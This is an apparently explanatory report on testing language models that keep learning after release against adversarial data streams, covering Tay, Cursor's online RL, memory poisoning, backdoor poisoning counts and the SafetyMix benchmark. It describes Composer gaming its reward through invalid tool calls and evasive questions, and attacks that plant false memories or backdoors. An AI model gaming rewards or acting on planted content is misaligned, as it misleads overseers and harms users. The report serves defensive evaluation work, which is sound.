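# Evaluating language models that keep learning from streamed adversarial data

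## Models that learn after release

Developers usually train a language model, test it, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version. Some systems keep learning after release, from users' messages, from ratings and corrections, or from notes they keep about earlier conversations. Anyone who can supply that material can try to corrupt the system with it. An evaluation therefore has to cover what the system learns in use as well as what it could do at release.

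The best-known failure of this kind is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed to imitate the speech of a 19-year-old American. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's claim that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay posted similar ones. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

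Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after Tay's launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies, stress-tested the bot and prepared for many types of abuse, but not for the coordinated attack in which a small group of users exploited a vulnerability. He did not identify the vulnerability. Microsoft also had experience with a similar bot, Xiaoice, but with a different group of users, the 15 million people who by Fortune's count were talking with it on the Chinese network Weibo.

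How much Tay learned in those hours is unclear. It posted many of its worst tweets after users told it to "repeat after me", and a bot can echo a sentence without learning anything. It posted other replies, including a denial of the Holocaust, without that command. Outsiders could not tell whether Tay had learned these from users that day or from its original training data.

Meta tried a more cautious design in August 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot open to the American public. Visitors could mark a reply as good or bad and give a reason, and Meta planned to train later versions on the conversations it collected. Because the training came later, the researchers could first remove trolls' contributions. They built a benchmark, SafetyMix, for this problem.

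### Where learning normally stops

A model's *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each of its internal units influences the others. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model's output is close to what the developer wants. It begins with a long phase on a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains the resulting model further on a smaller, more targeted set of data, such as examples of good answers. A saved copy of the weights is called a *checkpoint*, and its weights normally stay frozen after the developer releases it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer on continual learning, gives the example of a user who praises a model during a chat, which does not change the model's weights.

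The model can still use its *context*, the text it can read while it writes a reply. This consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the system has added. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction usually holds for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't carry over to the next one unless another part of the system has saved it.

Developers have two technical reasons to freeze the weights. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, which *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) defines as new data overwriting what a model learned earlier. The same weights hold old and new knowledge, so a model plastic enough to learn a new task easily is also liable to lose an old one, and whoever trains it has to balance plasticity against stability. The other reason is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants items in a model's training data to make it behave in a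 chosen way. Transformer considers freezing a good thing given present limitations, because bad actors could easily turn a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback. An attacker has to poison a frozen model's data before training ends, but can keep trying against a model that keeps learning for as long as the service runs, and can watch what each attempt does.

### Updating the weights from user feedback

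The most direct way for a released model to keep learning is to continue training the model itself. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer either presses a key to accept a suggestion or ignores it, and Cursor turns that choice into a reward, a number that training is meant to increase.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, work through a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

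0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At 10% the expected reward is −0.15, and the model does better to stay silent. Nobody writes this threshold into the model as a rule. It emerges from many small adjustments to the weights, each of which makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

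The method needs fresh data, because the calculation holds only for actions that the current version of the model took. Cursor therefore releases a new checkpoint, collects users' reactions and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson and colleagues described the system. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

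*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports the same approach for Composer, a larger model that writes and edits code on request. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the word-pieces that models read and write) from live use, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The company then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

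The training also taught Composer two unwanted habits. The model calls tools to do things such as read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because part of the reward depended on the code it changed. Its rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the engineers had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

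Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain in live training than in a simulator, because real users complain when the work does not get done. This is plausible as long as users want the product to work. Cursor does not discuss, in either of its two posts, users who deliberately accept bad suggestions or feign dissatisfaction. Both of Composer's lapses involved weaknesses in how behaviour was converted into reward, and such users would target the same step.

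### Adapters that change during use

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The usual form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and thin matrices of rank 32 add 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Training changes only these added weights, so frequent updates take little compute, and an operator can undo everything learned by removing the adapter.

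An adapter has few enough weights that it can be trained while the system is in use. This is called test-time learning. Suppose a user uploads a long contract. Before answering, the system could take a few training steps on the contract's text, so that its adapter predicts the wording better, and then reply using the updated adapter. It could discard the adapter when the conversation ends or keep it for the next one. A hostile document can affect later conversations only if the system keeps the adapter.

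*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for continual learning as a service, describes a system in which the model keeps what it learns. Applications use the model through an ordinary chat interface. The system stores each exchange with a score, trains an adapter on random batches of stored exchanges, and loads the new adapter into the running model. Old exchanges stay available for a set number of updates, so the system can learn several times from an event that happens only once.

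Researchers tested resistance to manipulation on 100 scenarios from IH-Challenge, a benchmark in which the developer's instructions set several rules and a user tries to make the model break one. A second model played the user, with up to three attempts per scenario, and adapted after each verdict from a grading program. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, kept the rules in 54.3% of cases against a single attempt, 27.2% against three, and 16.1% against five.

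Fallah and colleagues trained a model on a stream of scenarios using three methods. With the best method, the model kept the rules in 75.2% of cases. In that method, a slowly changing copy of the model receives the grader's feedback, and the model learns to match the copy's corrected answers. When they instead left the weights unchanged and put the record of past attacks and verdicts into the context, the model kept the rules in 24.1% of cases, slightly below the model with no help. This version also forgot more, with its score on earlier groups of scenarios falling by an average of 8.9 points from its best, compared with 4.2 points for the trained adapter.

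CLaaS is good evidence that a model can learn to resist attacks by encountering them. The experiment includes a stream, an adapting attacker and a measure of forgetting, all of which a full evaluation needs. But the attacker could write the messages and had no way to falsify the grading program's verdicts, so every hostile message reached training with a correct label. The researchers also measured transfer on later scenarios that came from the same category and the same attacking model as the earlier ones. CLaaS therefore does not show what happens when the feedback is hostile or when the method of attack is new.

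### Written memories

A system can also learn without changing any weights. It saves a note outside the model, then later looks it up, a step called retrieval, and adds it to the context. The model reads the note like any other text, so the note can affect its answers immediately.

ChatGPT has saved notes about its users since April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts that in the first version, users typically had to ask ChatGPT to remember something, such as a trip to Singapore in July. The note then stayed as written, so ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore months after the user had gone home. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats without a request. The version OpenAI introduced in June 2026 also revises those memories, so that a note about a coming trip becomes a note about a past one.

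The change from requested to automatic notes matters for security because a statement can now enter the store without anyone deciding to save it. Mistakes already get in without an attacker. Clubic's *ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude peuvent se mélanger les pinceaux* reports that the journalist Andrew Grush ran an imaginary stock-market simulation with ChatGPT, which was still citing it as fact in unrelated conversations six months later. The same article mentions researchers who planted a false memory in an agent with a single email. Saved memories can also be awkward to remove. According to OKDiario's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA*, deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete the memories saved from it, and a user who wants a fact gone has to delete it from every source that holds it.

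Memories can record lessons about work as well as facts about a person. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) whose weights stay frozen while a memory system learns from feedback after each task. The weakest feedback in the experiment is a single bit that records whether the database the agent was working on ended in the correct state. In a business, that bit might come from a customer who confirms that a problem is solved. As in CLaaS, the feedback used for learning is correct, so the experiment tests whether so little feedback is enough without addressing how noisy real feedback is.

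### What is in use at the end of 2026

Written memory is by far the most widespread of these methods. Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (30 November 2026) describes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude reusing information from earlier conversations. OpenAI released its newest memory system to paying American users first, then to other countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, but what it remembers depends on each user's plan, region and settings.

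Companies also train models on user behaviour for narrower commercial products. Besides Cursor, they include Trajectory, a start-up that retrains open models for other companies. One of its first customers, Decagon, makes customer-service assistants. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) explains that the system examines conversations the assistant had to hand to a human, then uses them to reduce similar failures. By November 2026, the legal-software company Harvey and the finance company Rogo were also using the platform, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*.

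It is debatable whether this counts as continual learning. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* reports that in May 2026 Trajectory updated its models once a week, with no changes between updates. Michael Elabd, one of the founders, wants to move to daily updates and perhaps to an update after every interaction. For an evaluator, the interval matters more than the name, because weekly updates leave time to inspect the data and test the result, while updates after every interaction leave almost none.

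Adapters that learn within a conversation are still mainly a research subject, and CLaaS itself is a prototype. Designs that build learning into the model are also mainly at the research stage. Google's Titans, for example, runs a small memory module beside a frozen core, and the module updates its own weights when the input is surprising. Models that edit themselves are more experimental still. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights altered some of them directly and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gains did not accumulate because each session started from the original weights, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

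### Why a release test goes out of date

A system's state is everything it has kept from earlier data and can use later. It consists of the system's weights θ, including any adapter, and its stored memories m. A test on the day of release measures the system at θ₀ and m₀, where m₀ is usually empty. A month later the system runs at θₜ and mₜ, which depend on the data it has received since release, on its update rule, and often on the order in which the data arrived.

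Composer could go through 144 versions in a 30-day month at one checkpoint every five hours, while Trajectory's weekly schedule would produce about four. An assistant that learns only through written memories keeps the same weights θ, but its memory m differs from one user to the next. A tester with a fresh account therefore sees roughly what a new customer sees and learns little about how the assistant behaves for an account with two years of notes.

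In the CLaaS experiment, one released model's rule-keeping rose from 27.2% to 75.2% after 100 scenarios. With another training method it reached 43.9%, and when that method kept old exchanges for twice as long, training collapsed. Because all of these runs began from the same checkpoint, no test of that checkpoint could have distinguished between them.

Cursor's practice of testing every new version before deployment is a partial answer, because it can catch a decline only in what the test suites measure. It was monitoring that revealed that Composer was asking questions to avoid risky edits, and Microsoft tested Tay for many kinds of abuse but still missed the kind that occurred. To predict how a system will behave in a month, a tester has to run the learning process on a stream like the one it will encounter, including hostile items, and test again after release as the real stream diverges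 from the simulated one.

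## Defining the learner, the attacker and the unwanted content

A score from testing a learner on a stream of adversarial data means little unless the tester has defined beforehand how the learner changes, what the attacker can do, and which changes count as unwanted. A tester who sets these definitions afterwards can fit them to the result, even without meaning to.

### How the learner changes

One formula covers most learners:

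state(t) = U(state(t − 1), item(t)).

Here item(t) is the t-th item in the stream, and U is the update rule, which combines the old state with the new item. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) use this form for a model's weights in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, and it fits a store of written memories just as well.

One of their examples is a learner that estimates an average from a series of numbers. In the simplest version, with a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest number. If the estimate is 0 and an attacker sends 10, it moves to 1. After ten legitimate values of 0 it falls to about 0.35, and after fifty to about 0.005. The harm an item does therefore depends on what follows it as well as on its content.

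For a language model, the description of U starts with what can change, which may be the weights, an adapter, a memory store or several of these. Agents may also save *skills*, procedures they reuse in later tasks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), a study of dormant attacks, treats the session's context, memory and skills as three separate places where hostile content can persist. A tester who inspects only the memory store would miss an instruction saved in a skill.

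The tester also has to record when updates happen, because a probe sent before an update runs will not detect its effects. Some systems update after each message, some at the end of a conversation, and some in batches, as Cursor does with Composer every five hours.

The text a system learns from may include the user's words, outside documents, the model's own replies and users' ratings. The choice of text limits what an attacker can do. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that trains on rated replies. The attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes every reply, so the attacker can only reinforce something the model could already produce.

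A model that learns from its own output can also reinforce its own errors. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that treat a stored detail about a user as true and so prompt replies that strengthen the stored profile. Summaries can preserve hostile material in different words, which *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls memory laundering. A tester should therefore keep the summaries a system writes along with the messages it receives.

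### Who shares the state and when it resets

Suppose 1,000 accounts each send a system ten messages, and an attacker runs ten of the accounts. In each design below, 100 of the 10,000 messages (1%) are hostile, but their effects differ greatly between designs.

| Design | Where the 100 hostile messages end up | What the test has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| State resets after each conversation | In the attacker's own conversations, until each one ends | Whether hostile text, such as a pasted document, changes later answers in the same conversation |
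| Each user has a lasting state | In ten accounts that hold nothing else; the other 990 hold none | Whether hostile documents can reach a victim's state, and whether the effect lasts into later conversations |
| All users share one lasting state | In one state, mixed with 9,900 honest messages | Whether an honest user starts to get unwanted answers |

If the model is reset after each conversation, every conversation is a separate short stream, and the tester can run thousands of them independently and in any order, as long as each probe comes before the reset. When conversations share a state, the whole stream is a single experiment. A thousand probes at the end of one run all measure the same state, so the tester has to repeat the entire run with the items in a different order to learn how much the result varies by chance.

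Both lasting designs exist. In Hillel and colleagues' system, one user's ratings change the model for everybody. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants that extract facts from a group's conversation and store them in a shared memory, so any member's message can affect the answers others get. Even if each user has a separate memory, the attacker can plant text in a web page, shared document or email that the victim asks the assistant to read.

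A tester should check the separation between users instead of assuming it. The survey on memory security describes an experiment with synthetic users in which a pooled search returned one user's entries to another. Splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each blocked the leak.

A reset rule that wipes the system's state between interactions can make a vulnerable system look sound, because the test cannot detect attacks in which hostile content arrives in one interaction and takes effect in a later one. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* found that agents that mostly resisted attacks within one interaction remained vulnerable to these delayed attacks.

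### What the attacker can do

A *threat model* is a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) offers a usable template that lists the assets at risk, the people involved, the attacker's goals and capabilities, and the routes of attack. Its attacker is an ordinary user who cannot read or write the memory directly but can send as many messages as the service's rate limits allow. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the attacker cannot alter the weights or the surrounding software and controls only one input channel in each scenario, so the tester knows which channel a successful attack used.

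Evaluations need to report the amount of adversarial data as both a share and a count. Bose and colleagues give every item the same probability of being adversarial, which imitates a large population with a few hostile users. The count therefore varies between runs. With a probability of 1% and 10,000 items, it averages 100 and usually falls between 80 and 120.

The number of hostile documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, in this case producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 hostile documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's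 training text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack when the hostile examples were scattered at random.

Hillel and colleagues report a similar result for ratings. After they trained a model on 100 hostile ratings that favoured false financial news, mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it chose the false headline in 73% of two-option questions, up from 34% before the attack. Reporting only that 1% of the ratings were adversarial leaves out the more informative number.

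Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more hostile examples when each training batch contained many of them. They hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on hostile data for the attack to succeed. If a learner updates in batches, testers should therefore record which items went into each batch.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box* (full access to the system's details) to *black-box* (no access). Collins and Dasgupta (2020), in *Adversarial Online Learning*, add a grey-box attacker who can make a few trial queries. In their work on fooling text classifiers, this attacker used fewer resources than the white-box one and did better than the black-box one. White-box tests guard against relying on secrecy for protection, while grey-box tests are closer to what a customer with a few accounts could do.

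The tester must also decide whether the attacker responds to what the learner does. Bose and colleagues call an attacker static if it prepares all its data in advance, and dynamic if it chooses each item after watching the learner. A tester can store a static attack as a file and replay it exactly. A dynamic attack needs a program that reads the learner's replies and writes the next item, which complicates the comparison with a frozen run. Dynamic attacks can do more damage, and a provider whose users see every reply has little reason to rule them out. Bose and colleagues derive upper limits on that damage, but can so far compute them only for estimating averages and for simple binary classifiers.

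The attacker's goal determines which probes can detect a successful attack. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, so probes without the trigger would not detect successful poisoning.

### Attacking the final model or the whole stream

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two attacker goals that call for different attacks. For a stream of T items, let w(t) be the model after t items and f(w) the harm done by model w, such as its error rate. In the *semi-online* setting, the attacker maximises f(w(T)), the harm done by the final model. In the *fully online* setting, the attacker maximises the sum of f(w(t)) over all T steps. In both settings, the attacker knows the whole stream in advance and may alter at most K items.

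The averaging learner shows why the two goals differ. In a stream of 50 items, a hostile value of 10 shifts the final estimate by 1 if it comes last, but by almost nothing if it comes first. Summed over the whole stream, the harm is almost 10 if the item comes first and only 1 if it comes last. An attacker who wants to damage the final model should therefore insert the item late, while one who wants to cause harm over the whole period should insert it early.

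Wang and Chaudhuri found roughly this pattern in experiments on two-way classification of digits, clothing, spam and synthetic data. When the learner's step size was constant or shrank slowly, the best semi-online attacks fell near the end of the stream, while the best fully online attacks fell mostly near the beginning. When the step size shrank quickly, attacks concentrated at the start in both settings, because later items could barely change the model.

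The semi-online setting suits a company that trains a model for a week and then releases it, since users interact only with the final version. The fully online setting suits an assistant that continually updates its memory while people use it, because they are exposed to every intermediate state. A tester who does not know which case applies can report both the harm at the end of the stream and the average harm over the stream.

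*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) uses the earlier names for the attackers but defines them differently. Its fully online attacker knows only the stream so far and can add items only at positions fixed beforehand, which is closer to a hostile user's situation. Because "fully online" now has more than one meaning, a test report should state the attacker's goal, knowledge and positions instead of relying on the label.

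One study of learners protected by a filter that rejects suspicious items sorted the outcomes of semi-online attacks into three regimes. In the "easy" regime, the attacker can rapidly move the model to a chosen target with a simple method. In the "hard" regime, no attack reaches the target, however many items the attacker adds. In the intermediate regime, attacks can work, but less simply or less quickly than in the easy one.

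A filter that limits only the size of each input always left the learner in the easy regime, where each halving of the remaining distance to the attacker's target took about the same number of extra items. A filter that compared each item with the averages of the two classes did much better, and could put the learner in the hard regime while still accepting 70% to 80% of the clean data. In the fully online experiments, with 10% of the stream hostile, error was usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of the data, because stricter settings blocked too much legitimate learning.

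The damage an attacker can do also depends on the difficulty of the legitimate task. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker who adds one hostile item for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of clean items in a very simple task. In a task with 10,000 dimensions, where each clean item gives the learner information about only one of them, the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean items.

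These results all concern linear classifiers, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to language models. But evaluations of language models also need to specify the filter as part of the learner, and to include both material the model already knows well and material it has to learn from the stream.

### A policy for unwanted content

The policy has to separate four things a model can do with a claim. Suppose the stream contains the false claim that a town's tap water is unsafe. A model mentions the claim when it writes that the phrase "the tap water is unsafe" appears in several posts. It reports a belief when it writes that some residents think the water is unsafe. It asserts the claim when it tells a user that the water is unsafe. It acts on the claim when it adds bottled water to a shopping order without being asked.

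A workable policy allows accurate mentions and reports, and counts assertions and actions as unwanted. False reports are also unwanted. For example, "most doctors think the water is unsafe" makes a false claim about what doctors think.

Graders often confuse the first category with the third. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of texts in which one made a false or hateful claim and the other quoted the claim to rebut it. The models had to say whether each text used the claim or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, misclassified 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation as making the claim. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors. Newer models may do better, but such errors can still distort an evaluation. At a 23% error rate, a learner that rebutted the planted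 claim in every answer would appear to have absorbed it in 23% of them.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) distinguishes confirming that a user holds a belief from judging whether the belief is true, and notes that models in earlier tests often failed to acknowledge a belief when it was false. If a user thinks the tap water is unsafe, a memory store can correctly record that the user thinks so, but recording "the tap water is unsafe" as a fact is contamination.

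The policy can count a claim as believed when the model asserts it, or relies on it, in answer to questions that do not repeat the stream's wording. This avoids having to settle whether language models really believe anything. A model can come to believe a claim in this sense even when the source is doubtful. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents and found that consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the false fact mattered more than how credible the documents looked.

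A model's answer can depend on the form of the question, so the policy should specify the question format. After Hillel and colleagues' attack, a model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. When the question was open-ended and asked what the animal was, the model reverted to its original answer in all the smaller experiments, and gave the false one only 16% of the time after 5,000 hostile ratings.

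Actions need their own tests because a model can act badly without asserting anything. In the same study, an attack led the model to write code with a security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured storage and action separately for false memories planted through documents. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, and when models later retrieved such a memory, they took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases. If a system stored 95% of planted memories, retrieved half of those when relevant and acted on 60% of what it retrieved, it would act on about 29% of all planted memories (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6). This overall rate alone would not show which step a defence had improved.

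### Trying the policy on hard cases

A user might teach the learner a fact that offends people, such as that a celebrated national leader owned slaves. A policy that bans anything offensive would penalise the learner for learning history. A better policy allows the fact but treats contempt for a group, and any generalisation the fact does not support, as unwanted.

Disputed claims need a different rule. Economists disagree, for example, about how much a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment. In such cases, the unwanted change is that the model starts to present one side as settled because the stream repeated it often. The policy should cite a dated summary of the evidence so that graders do not rely on their own opinions. It should also let the model change its answer when an item in the stream contains sound new evidence.

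Whether a learner should adopt a requested style depends on who shares its state. A user who asks for blunt answers with swearing is entitled to them, and a learner that ignores the request is less useful. But if the request makes the model swear at everyone, the learner has let one user decide how it talks to the others. A style request also doesn't justify new claims, so a model asked to sound like a conspiracy theorist should not start asserting conspiracies in other conversations.

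The policy has to judge the model's behaviour, whatever the user's motives, because users can sincerely approve of unacceptable content. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised the model for a reply that broke its safety rules. The praise was probably sincere, and a system that learns from praise would learn to break those rules again.

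Before generating the stream, the tester can ask two people who did not write the policy to judge a few dozen such cases. Where they disagree, the policy's wording needs revision. Once the test begins, the policy should stay fixed.

### Whether such attacks can be bounded and scored

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, doubt that research on language models can reach the rigour of earlier work on images. In the standard image problem, an attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Text has no comparable limit, because any input might produce a harmful output, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful. Some successes are also trivial. Getting a model to repeat an offensive sentence on request shows little about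 the model, which also makes Tay's record hard to interpret.

Data poisoning is the only one of the six research areas they review that has all seven of the difficulties they list. The attacker's goals are vague, malicious data can enter at several stages of training, and a clean baseline may require a training run that costs millions of dollars. Using another model as the judge introduces that model's errors. In the extreme case, a defence that used the same judge to block replies would get a perfect score whether or not it worked.

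Part of this objection is weaker for a system that learns after release. The baseline is the released model, so the tester has to run the stream a second time but doesn't have to train a model from scratch. A written policy that lists claims also gives the judge a narrower question than whether a reply is harmful.

The lack of a natural limit is a harder objection to answer, but the pixel limit was also a convention. Researchers knew that real attackers need not obey it, but adopted it so they could compare methods under the same conditions. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend well-defined sub-problems for research aimed at scientific understanding. They also warn that a decade of research has not solved even the pixel problem, so a clear definition does not guarantee progress.

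A limited threat model lets evaluators compare learners under a specified attack, but it does not guarantee that a learner will resist other attacks. Suppose an attacker with ten ordinary accounts and 100 prepared messages makes learner A assert 12 of 40 listed false claims, and learner B only 4. Another laboratory can repeat the test and dispute the result, but it cannot infer that B would withstand 1,000 messages or an untested method.

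## Building the stream of data

A test stream needs legitimate material as well as attacks, because a learner that ignored everything would pass a test made only of attacks. The table lists five ingredients, with examples for an imaginary assistant that the residents of a town use and teach.

| Ingredient | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | A resident asks for help with a letter | Attacks fill far more of the stream than they would in real use |
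| Useful new information | A new bus route has opened | A learner that learns nothing gets a good score |
| Legitimate corrections | The library now closes at eight instead of six | A learner that never revises what it knows gets a good score |
| Adversarial items | A false claim that the tap water is unsafe | The test contains no attack |
| Harmless twins | A true message about the tap water, of the same length and from the same kind of account | The tester cannot separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of reading about tap water |

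### Why the stream needs something worth learning

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tests assistants that remember their users' preferences. In its conversations, a user's preferences may stay the same or genuinely change, harmless noise (a sarcastic remark or a typo) may look like a change, or an attacker may plant a false preference in a document. No attacks succeeded against an assistant with no memory, and it recorded none of the noise, but it also followed none of the genuine changes. A memory that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of the genuine changes, but 51.6% of the attacks succeeded against it. For the system Hossain and colleagues designed, the figures were 83.5% and 11.5%.

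An over-cautious learner is harder to spot than one with no memory. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, trained small language models on a stream of short claims, some of them lies. In one version, a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to approve each claim, and it could see a trusted source for half of the invented people in the stream. After training, the learner asserted 6.4% of the lies, the same as before, so it would have scored perfectly on a stream that contained only lies. But it learned only 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% under a perfect judge, because Gemini rejected almost every true claim that had no source.

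Training a model to resist persuasion can produce the same fault. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained one version of Llama-3.1-70B only to hold its position, and another both to resist wrong arguments and to accept right ones. On a test containing only misinformation, the resist-only version looked best, accepting the misinformation in 15.1% of cases, against 22.7% for the balanced version and 60.8% for the original model.

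The ranking reversed on a test in which half the arguments were wrong and half would have corrected a mistake. The resist-only version ended with the right answer in 32.2% of cases and the balanced version in 74.6%. The resist-only version accepted 13.7% of the valid corrections, down from 61.5% before training. The test measured changed answers within a conversation, which may not last. Still, a stream without corrections would not reveal the same fault in a system that keeps what it learns.

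### Helpers and trolls in SafetyMix

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, Meta's benchmark for chatbots that learn from the public. Simulated users send short messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier with 128 million weights learns from those labels. The users include helpers, who label messages correctly, and six kinds of troll, who give incorrect labels.

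Each kind of user has a label-transition matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. A helper's matrix has 1 for both correct labels and 0 for both wrong ones. A standard troll in the main experiments gives the wrong label 80% of the time:

| | Troll marks it safe | Troll marks it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe message | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unsafe message | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose standard trolls send 100 messages, 90 safe and 10 unsafe, which are the proportions in the benchmark's source data. On average they mark 72 of the safe messages as unsafe and 8 of the unsafe ones as safe. If helpers send another 100 messages in the same proportions, the training set contains 84 messages marked unsafe, but only 12 of them are unsafe.

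Crowdworkers wrote the 30,000 source messages and made half of them deliberately hard to classify. For each experiment, Ju and colleagues drew 200 training messages, about ten per user, split evenly between helpers and one kind of troll. They kept the number small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. Labelling every message safe would give 90% accuracy on this set, so they averaged the accuracy on safe messages and the accuracy on unsafe messages, which gives 50% in that case.

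The table shows the resulting error rates with no filter, with a filter that combines evidence about users and individual messages, and with every mislabelled message removed.

| Mixed with helpers | Messages | Labels | No filter | Combined filter | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Standard | Correct | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard trolls | Standard | 80% flipped | 31% | 12% | 8% |
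| Master trolls | Hard to classify | 80% flipped | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | Standard | 80% random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | Standard and hard | Always "safe" | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | Standard and hard | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | Hard and unsafe | Always "safe" | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Most of the filters start with the same check. A program divides the training messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. It repeats this for each part. A per-example filter removes each message whose label disagrees with the prediction, and a per-user filter removes all messages from users whose labels disagree too often. The combined filter removes the worst users entirely, then removes suspicious messages from the others.

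Against standard trolls, removing individual messages left an error rate of 19%, removing whole users left 23%, and the combined filter left 12%. The combined filter caught 83% of the mislabelled messages, but only 54% of the messages it removed were mislabelled. Because it also removed correctly labelled messages, error rose slightly when there were no trolls, from 4% to 5%. Even removing every mislabelled message and nothing else left an error rate of 8% against standard trolls, because the classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

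No filter beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls, who send only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and mark them all safe. One method, which blends users' labels with the model's own predictions, matched ordinary training at 21%, and the others did worse, at 28% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier lacked correctly labelled examples of such messages to compare them with. A hostile user could easily behave this way, so a stream for testing filters should include attackers who send only the cases the learner finds hardest.

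The researchers also tried two filters on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, a filter that also considered a user's other messages identified the poor ones better than a filter that judged each message alone. This supports the idea that troublesome users tend to send more than one poor message. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered conversations, so this test does not show whether filtering improves what a model learns.

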